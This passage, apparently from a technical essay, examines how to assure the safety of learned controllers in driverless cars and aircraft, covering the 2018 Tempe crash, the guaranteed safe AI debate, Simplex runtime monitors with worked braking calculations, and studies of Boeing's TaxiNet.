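With a target of 10⁻⁴ and r = 0.2, q can be at most 1 in 2,000. By the 3/p rule, an engineer could show this with 6,000 independent demands, if someone can tell each time whether the assumption held. With a target of 10⁻⁹, q can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the engineer would need 600 million demands. So one method might be enough for a lenient target, but for a strict one the assumption is nearly as hard to test as the original safety claim.

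The argument therefore does not prove that a single method must fail. It puts the burden on the developer, who has to justify a very small q despite the following gaps:

| Failure mode | Formal verification | Anomaly detection | Redundancy | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar input | Missed: nobody put the overturned lorry in the stated set | Partly covered: monitors catch many strange objects, with many false alarms | Partly covered: lidar may detect what the camera network can't recognise | Missed: testers rarely sample what they haven't imagined |
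| Error on familiar input | Partly covered: proofs rule out errors close to chosen photographs | Partly covered: monitors trained on errors catch some | Partly covered: it helps when the channels make different errors | Covered, unless the errors are very rare |
| Wrong or missing requirement | Missed: the proof uses the same requirement | Missed: the scene may look ordinary | Missed: every channel follows the same requirement | Partly covered: a road trial may expose it |
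| Deliberate attack | Partly covered: proofs rule out tiny pixel changes but not printed patterns | Partly covered: attackers can design inputs that look normal | Partly covered: a pattern that fools cameras barely affects lidar | Missed: a random sample won't contain the attacker's pattern |
| Hardware or timing fault | Partly covered: a proof can bound running time but assumes working hardware | Partly covered: a dead camera is easy to notice | Covered, unless one cause disables every channel | Partly covered: tests find common faults but not rare ones |
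| Faulty interaction | Partly covered: a proof can check messages between programs but not a driver's attention | Missed: each component's input may look normal | Missed: extra channels add more interactions | Partly covered: trials of the whole car expose some |
| Change after deployment | Partly covered: engineers can rerun the proof after an update | Partly covered: a new scooter may look strange, but a bad update may not | Missed: one update can affect every channel | Missed: old results describe the old car and the old streets |

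These marks are judgements, and a developer with a particular system in mind could argue for changing some. But only two of the 28 cells show full coverage, and every method misses at least two failure modes. Wrong requirements are the worst gap. Testing can reveal them only if the people assessing the results use their own judgement instead of the specification, so even all four methods together might miss one.

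### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. It hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software recorded no sensor faults. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

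| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her, and what the car did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
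| 1.2 | A bicycle fully in the car's lane; the software recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Still a bicycle; the car sounded an alarm and prepared to slow down gently |

The designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her label, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

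When the car first detected her, she was more than 100 metres away. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, which stops a car at that speed in about 29 metres, or somewhat more because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By the time it recognised the emergency, the car could no longer stop before hitting her within those limits. The software then went through the one-second delay, which Uber had added to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, it was supposed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. It would not, so the car began to slow gently and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

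Volvo had built an emergency braking system into the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies thought the two systems' radars would interfere, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

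The last protection was the operator in the driver's seat. NTSB investigators found that she had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and had looked up only about a second before the impact. They called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber's cars had not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test sites.

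These protections failed together because most of them depended on the operator. Uber accepted the delay, the gentle braking and the loss of Volvo's system because it expected her to step in, but it had no effective way to make sure she was watching.

Rushby argues in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that monitors based on the rules of safe driving would "surely" have prevented this crash and two others involving Teslas. He also suggests checking that labels change smoothly over time. The woman's label would have failed that check, because it changed from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. He is probably right that a monitor could have helped in Tempe, since the sensors had detected her in time. But a monitor that braked whenever a label changed abruptly would have produced the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid.

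### Two aircraft and a robotaxi

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched nose-down twice near Learmonth, Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had three units measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and one of them was sending false spikes. The flight-control software was meant to reject these by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds after each spike, but a second spike at the end of that interval could get through.

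*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes the failure to a poor spike-rejection algorithm. Airbus used diverse software elsewhere in the flight controls, but this algorithm had no diverse backup. The redundant sensors and diverse computers could not protect against an error in the step that connected them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had less protection. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too steep, to make the aircraft handle more predictably. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Before the first crash, however, the pilots'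 manual did not describe MCAS, and on most of the aircraft the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began its standard response of pulling over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but the designers' rule did not allow for a person under the car.

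These accidents are good evidence that the assumptions fail in practice. They are much weaker evidence of how often they fail, because investigators study crashes that happened, not those that protections prevented. The accidents also don't prove that several methods are always necessary. In Tempe, Volvo's ordinary emergency braking might have been enough on its own.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think that safety could rest mostly on mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof that the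 system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of their approach by how much safety it would provide. The options for a world model range from having none, through simulators that learn from data, to models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. They argue that testing cannot give high confidence in advanced systems, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

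A world model for a car can allow for every movement a pedestrian might make within some limit, instead of predicting exactly what each pedestrian will do. The verifier then has to prove that the car is safe whichever movement the pedestrian chooses. Suppose the model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds and 10 metres to stop. In that time a pedestrian could move 4 metres. The car can keep its speed and be certain of stopping in time only if nobody within the next 10 metres is less than 4 metres from its path. On a busy street, it would have to slow down much of the time. The model would still be wrong if a child ran at 4 metres per second.

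The most common objection is that such guarantees apply to the model and not to the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) notes that engineers used a formal tool to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk to Mars missions to programming and software failures, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He adds that driverless cars are an obvious market for guarantees about the physical world, yet none comes with a proof that it will not crash. Even structural engineers, he says, use their models to produce estimates rather than guarantees.

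In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time studying the threats directly, though he still wants formal methods to be one part of a portfolio.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also explain how to include the model's errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps, the plan will be safe in reality with probability at least

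(1 − ε)ⁿ

At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for an hour is only about 96.5%. To guarantee an hourly failure probability below 10⁻⁹, ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula is pessimistic, because a wrong prediction often does no harm. But a developer would need strong evidence about the model's errors to claim a small ε, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to that evidence.

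Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the real world departs from the model, a runtime monitor can detect this and switch the system to a more cautious backup.

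The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Ammann replies that engineers can specify which situations the system must avoid without specifying safety in general, or prove only that a backup controller could still recover from wherever the system is. She concedes that the approach works best in areas that science understands well, and less well where the outcome depends on what individual people do.

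A comment published with Dickson's essay argues that he attacks the boldest proposals and treats the more careful ones as if they were the same. This is fair, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept probabilities as well as absolute proofs. But their more careful proposal combines several methods. Their own example of a driverless car includes runtime monitors, which check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and one or more backup systems. City traffic is also a difficult case by Ammann's own criterion, because it depends heavily on what individual people do.

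Recent work has moved towards software. Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to demonstrate this approach. In November 2025 it dropped plans to pay a team £18 million to develop specialised AI for the purpose, and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

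By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director of *Safeguarded AI* and made cybersecurity its first application. She thought an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme still aims to reach transport and other physical systems, and it includes runtime monitoring as a form of defence in depth. Starting with software makes sense because engineers can describe software's surroundings much more exactly than they can describe a street, but it also means the programme has not yet tested its central idea on a problem as open-ended as driving.

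### Where one proof is nearly enough

A single proof can provide most of the assurance when the system is small, its surroundings are predictable and its specification includes everything that matters. The seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system, is an example. Ammann reports that it and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The tests included real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

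The Sizewell B nuclear reactor has two protection systems. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system does much less and needs no software. Its design is so simple that an engineer might reasonably claim it has no faults, although a regulator would probably accept high confidence in this rather than certainty.

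A warehouse robot works inside a fence, and an engineer wants it to have power only when the gate is closed and someone outside has pressed a reset button. The gate is either open or closed, and someone either has or has not pressed the button, so there are four combinations to check. A person can verify the logic in a minute without defining what a human looks like.

The proof still assumes that the gate switch works. If the switch sticks in the closed position, the robot can have power while somebody walks in. Engineers can add redundancy by fitting a second switch, and can test both regularly. Software has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. The requirement can also be wrong, for example if the engineer forgot a gap in the fence.

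A proof about the warehouse robot therefore depends on a short list of assumptions that people can inspect one by one, but nobody can list every assumption behind a proof about a car in a city. This is a good reason to keep the most critical part of a car as simple as possible.

### When another layer makes things worse

Defence in depth means using several protections, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. The psychologist James Reason compared these protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator looking away. Others are latent conditions, such as a company's decision to rely on that operator, which can exist for years before they contribute to an accident.

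The picture is easy to remember, but critics complain that it doesn't explain what the holes are or how to find them before an accident. It also makes the slices look separate, while real protections affect one another, and adding one can weaken others. In Tempe, the presence of an operator made it easier for Uber to weaken the automatic braking.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complicated, and leave so little time to react, that small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Safety devices can contribute to this because they add parts and connections. Volvo and Uber faced this kind of problem when they considered running two braking systems in one car. Switching one off removed the conflict but also removed the protection that system provided. The better solution was to make the two compatible. After the crash, Uber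 made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of nuclear weapons, described three ways redundancy can backfire. Extra components can create new shared failures. People may neglect a duty because they expect someone else, or a machine, to perform it. Organisations may also take more risk because they have extra protection, as when a company adds an emergency brake and then lets its cars drive faster. The Tempe operator's inattention resembles the neglect Sagan describes, although he was mainly concerned with people relying on other people.

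False alarms are the easiest of these harms to calculate. The car in the earlier example, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, fails to brake ten times per 100 million miles. Suppose a developer adds a second braking system that catches eight of these failures. But the new system also brakes unnecessarily once every 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these false brakings causes a rear-end crash, which adds ten crashes per 100 million miles.

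The second system might still be worthwhile, because a rear-end crash is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian. But the developer should probably work on its false alarms first. Halving them would prevent five crashes per 100 million miles, while catching every missed obstacle would prevent only two more failures.

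## Runtime assurance: a learned controller with a verified fallback

Runtime assurance lets a car use a neural network that nobody has proved safe, because a monitor can switch control to a simpler, verified program. If a few assumptions hold, the system stays safe however badly the learned controller behaves. For a car, the weakest assumption is that the monitor has accurate data about obstacles, which one of the most developed designs can guarantee only for stationary ones.

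### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the best-known form, the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well but comes with no guarantee. Here it is the learned controller.
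- The safe controller, or fallback, is simple enough to verify. Often it only brings the system to a halt.
- The decision module, called the monitor below, chooses which of the two is in control.

In the car, the learned controller steers and sets the speed. The fallback applies the brakes, and the monitor compares the gap ahead with the distance the car needs to stop. The fallback only has to keep the car safe from the moment it takes over, not drive well, so the proof that it does this can be short.

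The three parts can share a computer if a fault in one cannot spread to the others. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux and the monitor and fallback under a separate operating system with predictable timing. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one machine between several operating systems, keeps the two systems apart. If the network answers late or an attacker takes over the Linux side, the monitor can still switch to the fallback. The researchers tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented failures caused by the network.

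### Why the switching rule works

A state describes everything that affects what happens next, such as the car's speed and its distance from each obstacle. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the fallback, if it takes over at once, keeps the system safe from then on. If the fallback takes over in R and stays in control, the system stays in R, because the fallback keeps it safe from each state it reaches.

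The monitor checks the system at regular intervals and follows one rule:

The system uses the learned action only if every state it could reach up to and including the next check lies in R. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

Induction shows that this keeps the system safe. The system starts in R. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the monitor allows the learned action, the rule ensures that the system stays in R until the next check. If the monitor switches to the fallback, the system also stays in R, because the fallback never takes it outside. By induction, the system never leaves R, and since every state in R is safe, the system is always safe.

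The proof never mentions how the learned controller works, which is the attraction of the method. But it needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the car |
| --- | --- |
| The system starts in R. | Someone switches on the software when the car is already too close to a wall. |
| The monitor has the correct state. | The sensors miss a pedestrian. |
| The monitor's prediction includes every state that could really follow. | A cyclist swerves faster than the model allows. |
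| The fallback keeps the system in R. | The road is icy and the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes. |
| The monitor and the switch work, and work on time. | The computer overheats and skips a check. |

### A car at 20 metres per second

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. After the monitor orders braking, 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes act, and they then slow the car at 6 m/s². The car needs

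20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. For a speed v and a gap d, the fallback can take over safely if

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/12.

The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls below 43.3 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. At a gap of 44 metres the car could still stop in time, but by the next check the gap would be 42 metres and it no longer could. So the monitor has to trigger braking as soon as it measures a gap below 45.3 metres. If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would be going slightly faster by the next check, so the limit rises to 46.1 metres.

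During the half-second delay, the gap shrinks below the limit even though the car will stop in time. A complete description of the state must therefore also include the time when the monitor ordered the brakes.

As in the stop-sign proof, the assumed deceleration has to be correct. On a wet road where the car brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres to stop. If the monitor intervened only when the gap had shrunk to 45.3 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s.

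### What happened on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much an imperfect model matters. Their wheeled parcel-delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a set path. They calculated the recoverable set in advance, using equations that leave out effects such as wheel slip, and then injected faults into the main controller. The monitor had to predict the robot's state a short time ahead and switch to the fallback if that state lay outside the set.

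| Setting | How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest distance from the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation with the same equations as the proof | 0.05 s | 0.98 m |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | 0.05 s | 3.28 m |
| Real robot | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| Real robot | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| Real robot | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

Looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 simulated runs, where the equations were exactly right, but it failed badly on the real robot. The researchers found a longer look-ahead by experiment, so the proof no longer accounts for the robot's safety. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the fallback intervened 70 times on the real robot without a violation. By the 3/p rule, this supports a claim that fewer than about 4% of interventions fail, if the interventions were independent. The researchers would prefer to add wheel slip and motor delays to the equations,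 which would make the look-ahead part of the proof again.

They also tested the system on an urban track with a neural network that had learned from a human driver. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres in three runs, and the fallback took over briefly about once per run. Each monitoring decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available.

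### Correcting single actions

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the learned controller until the system has recovered. Other designs leave the learned controller in control and correct only its unsafe actions.

When a system has a limited number of states and actions, a shield can replace the controller's unsafe actions with safe ones. Engineers calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state. If the controller of a warehouse robot on a grid proposes a move into an occupied square, the shield substitutes a permitted move, and the controller chooses the next one as usual.

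A control barrier function does the same for continuous quantities such as speed. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at the edge. The controller may choose only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. So h may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never becomes negative. If the learned controller proposes an action that breaks this condition, a filter picks the closest action that satisfies it.

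For the car, ignoring the delay, let h = d − v²/12, the distance to spare after braking. The gap shrinks at speed v, so with acceleration a,

dh/dt = −v − va/6.

If α is 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ 6(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Gap | Distance to spare, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63.3 m | 30 m | 3 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
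| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

The filter stops the car from accelerating when the gap falls to 53.3 metres, then makes it brake harder as the gap shrinks. A Simplex monitor with no delay would do nothing until the gap was about 33 metres and then brake fully. Passengers and the driver behind would probably prefer the filter.

Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex anyway because filters have several drawbacks. A filter may have to solve an optimization problem at every step, and for some systems nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time. Limits on the brakes or steering can leave it with no acceptable action. Near the edge of the safe region, it may also switch its corrections on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery. Finding a valid function h for a complicated vehicle is also an open research problem.

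Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This is smoother than switching but harder to prove safe, because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into the post.

### When the monitor cannot see the obstacle

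All these designs fail if the obstacle is missing from the monitor's data. Suppose a person is standing 40 metres ahead of the car and no sensor detects her. The monitor treats the road as clear, calculates that every reachable state lies in R, and correctly follows its rule. The car hits her at 20 m/s. If the sensors detect her when she is only 25 metres away, the car still hits her at almost 15 m/s. The induction fails because the car had already left R and the monitor could not detect this.

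A copy of the learned detector would miss the same people, so Perception Simplex, a design from 2024, gives the monitor a different kind of obstacle detector. It applies a conventional algorithm to lidar data, with no learning, and reports only whether something is there. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Taller obstacles are therefore detectable from further away, which gives a maximum safe speed. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The detector is certain to find an obstacle 60 cm tall from 40 metres, and with the brakes and delay above, the car can stop in that distance from 19 m/s. A person lying in the road, 30 cm tall, is certain to be detected only from 10 metres, so the car would have to travel at about 8 m/s.

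The design is also very cautious. It treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path, and it can respond only by stopping completely. A van parked beside the road can therefore bring the car to a halt.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) reduces this caution by letting the monitor and the learned planner exchange information. When the monitor rejects a plan, it sends the planner the locations of the obstacles and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes otherwise. This exchange cannot weaken the guarantee, because the monitor checks every plan in the same way.

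The other exchange is more controversial because the monitor relies on the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries, and safety standards normally forbid a safety function to rely on unverified output. The monitor uses this estimate to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on a learned function is acceptable when it is independent of the function whose faults the monitor guards against, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other components. The monitor therefore may not use output from a component that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the monitor.

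They prove that if the learned obstacle detector fails and lane detection works, the car is as safe as with Perception Simplex. If both fail, it is less safe. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that a lane error makes the monitor fail too. The example uses f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4:

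| Design | Chance of an accident when both functions fail | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.36 |
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe in any case, just as one with faulty brakes is. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it does not establish how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. In their experiments, one end-to-end model produced lane estimates and obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun or heavy rain could easily spoil both, even though neither uses the other's output.

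The measured gains come from simulations in which the researchers made the learned system miss a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with either Simplex design. With the obstacle close by in the next lane, the car finished its route in one of ten runs under Perception Simplex and in seven of ten under Synergistic Simplex, which took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a monitor. In a separate simulator, sending obstacle locations to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs that might otherwise have ended in an emergency stop.

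The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the driving simulations had clear daylight and no traffic. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, since they only lengthen the gap, so the design may suit a motorway. Bansal and colleagues say crossing traffic remains an open problem, and the guarantee would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was walking across the road.

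### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

Researchers have used most of the methods described so far to study TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one version of the network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

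Several groups looked for failures before deployment, mostly in a flight simulator. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes how the network mistook another runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with an artificial patch, the aircraft completed its run. They also found that the aircraft did better when it started on the left side of the runway, because the camera on its right wing had a wider view from there.

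He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), found the same asymmetry in work for NASA and Boeing. They used a statistical program that learns from each simulated run and chooses the next one close to the boundary between success and failure. Almost no runs succeeded when the limit was 30 feet from the centreline, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. These limits are loose (40 feet is about 12 metres), but the researchers deliberately started many runs off-centre or at an angle.

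The network's performance depended heavily on the time of day because it was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. Images from earlier in the morning were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and caused errors.

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, turned such findings into rules for a monitor:

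| Finding or hazard | Rule during operation |
| --- | --- |
| The network fails in afternoon light. | Operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. |
| From some starting positions and headings, the aircraft strays too far. | Start only inside the region that the simulations found safe. |
| Dirt on certain parts of the lens defeats the first network. | Switch to a second network, which is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. |
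| The aircraft could run off the side of the runway. | Raise an alarm if it stays right of the centreline and points further right for more than 10 seconds, and likewise on the left. |

If one network breaks a rule, the monitor checks whether the other network can do the job. If neither can, the monitor hands over to a verified fallback. He and colleagues suggest that the fallback might estimate the aircraft's position from its past movement, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

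This is a good way to join the methods, because the analysis identifies where the network is weak and the monitor can check for those conditions. A simpler monitor might shut the network down for any speck on the lens, even though dirt in most parts of the image is harmless. But the rules are only as good as the simulations behind them. If none failed, 30,000 runs would be enough to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but at about three minutes each they would take two months on one simulator. Some of the rules also look lenient. He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m., yet their rule allows operation until 2:30. One rule in the 2022 design allows a heading error of more than 10 degrees to last about ten seconds. At the permitted speed of nearly 5 m/s, the aircraft would drift almost 9 metres sideways in that time, far beyond Boeing's 1.5 metres, though other rules might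 raise an alarm sooner.

Neither of these two papers measures how much safer the aircraft became with the monitor and fallback in place. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) comes closer to testing the whole system. A team led by Collins Aerospace integrated several different monitors with Boeing's autonomy platform and tested them there. The team used an architecture that follows an industry standard for runtime assurance (ASTM F3269), formally checked that architecture, and generated critical components automatically from their specifications. When the team put a simulated defect into the network, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism can work, but a demonstration with chosen defects cannot give a failure rate.

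The team's slides, Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), raise the question of whether anyone can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. This question applies to the whole approach. It may be possible for taxiing, because satellite positioning and a runway map can locate the aircraft without a camera, but nothing comparable can locate pedestrians.

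### Too much caution, and nowhere to stop

A monitor designed for the worst case will often intervene when nothing is wrong. If the car's designer always assumes wet roads, the monitor must brake at gaps of about 77 metres instead of 43, even on a dry day. The car would be slow and irritating, and drivers or companies might be tempted to switch the monitor off.

One remedy is to adapt R to current conditions. Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature, and the robot used only the sets that applied to the path ahead. They also gave it two fallbacks, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that recovered sooner. In simulation, using both let the main controller stray up to 0.71 metres before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.60 metres for the slow fallback alone. But on the real robot, with a half-second look-ahead,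 the pair exceeded the limit in three of 43 interventions, while each fallback alone stayed within it. The robot also has to estimate the curvature correctly, just as a car would have to measure how slippery the road is.

The method is hardest to apply where stopping is not safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and an aircraft that stops on a runway may block one that is landing. Collins Aerospace therefore made limiting unnecessary stops one of its goals. An aircraft in the air cannot stop at all, so its fallback has to fly to a runway and land, and R contains only states from which it can reach a runway. If an aircraft can glide 10 metres forward for each metre of height it loses, at a height of 1,000 metres it must stay within 10 kilometres of a place to land, less a margin for wind and turns. The fallback must also navigate and avoid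 other traffic, which makes the proof about it longer.

A monitor that checks only for immediate danger can let the system get into a situation where it has no good options. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that were safe at the time but made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run short of fuel. The car completed 44% of its missions both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only for collisions and similar hazards. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, it completed 73%. A failed mission is usually just a nuisance for a delivery van but can be fatal for an aircraft low on fuel, so the aircraft's monitor has to make this prediction too.

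### Designs in industry

Companies have published similar designs. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It is a set of rules for checking what the planning software wants to do. One of them gives the minimum gap to a car in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

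The following car is travelling at v and the front car at w. The rule assumes that the front car brakes at B, while the following car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at b. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 22 metres. This is about half the distance needed for a stationary obstacle, because the front car travels 25 metres before it stops. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, it decelerates faster than B and the gap is too short.

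The formula takes the positions of other cars as given. Mobileye has described two separate perception systems intended to make those positions more reliable, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Waymo's safety reports describe a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, along with backup brakes and steering and a separate collision-avoidance system. These descriptions show that both companies use fallbacks, but not how often the fallbacks work when needed.

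### Retraining changes what the monitor is worth

The induction proof holds for any learned controller, so a developer can retrain the controller as often as necessary without changing the monitor, but only if all five assumptions hold. In practice, a monitor misses some hazards, and its value depends on whether it catches the mistakes the controller actually makes.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that training the controller further could make the monitor less effective. The extra training could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the controller safer on its own.

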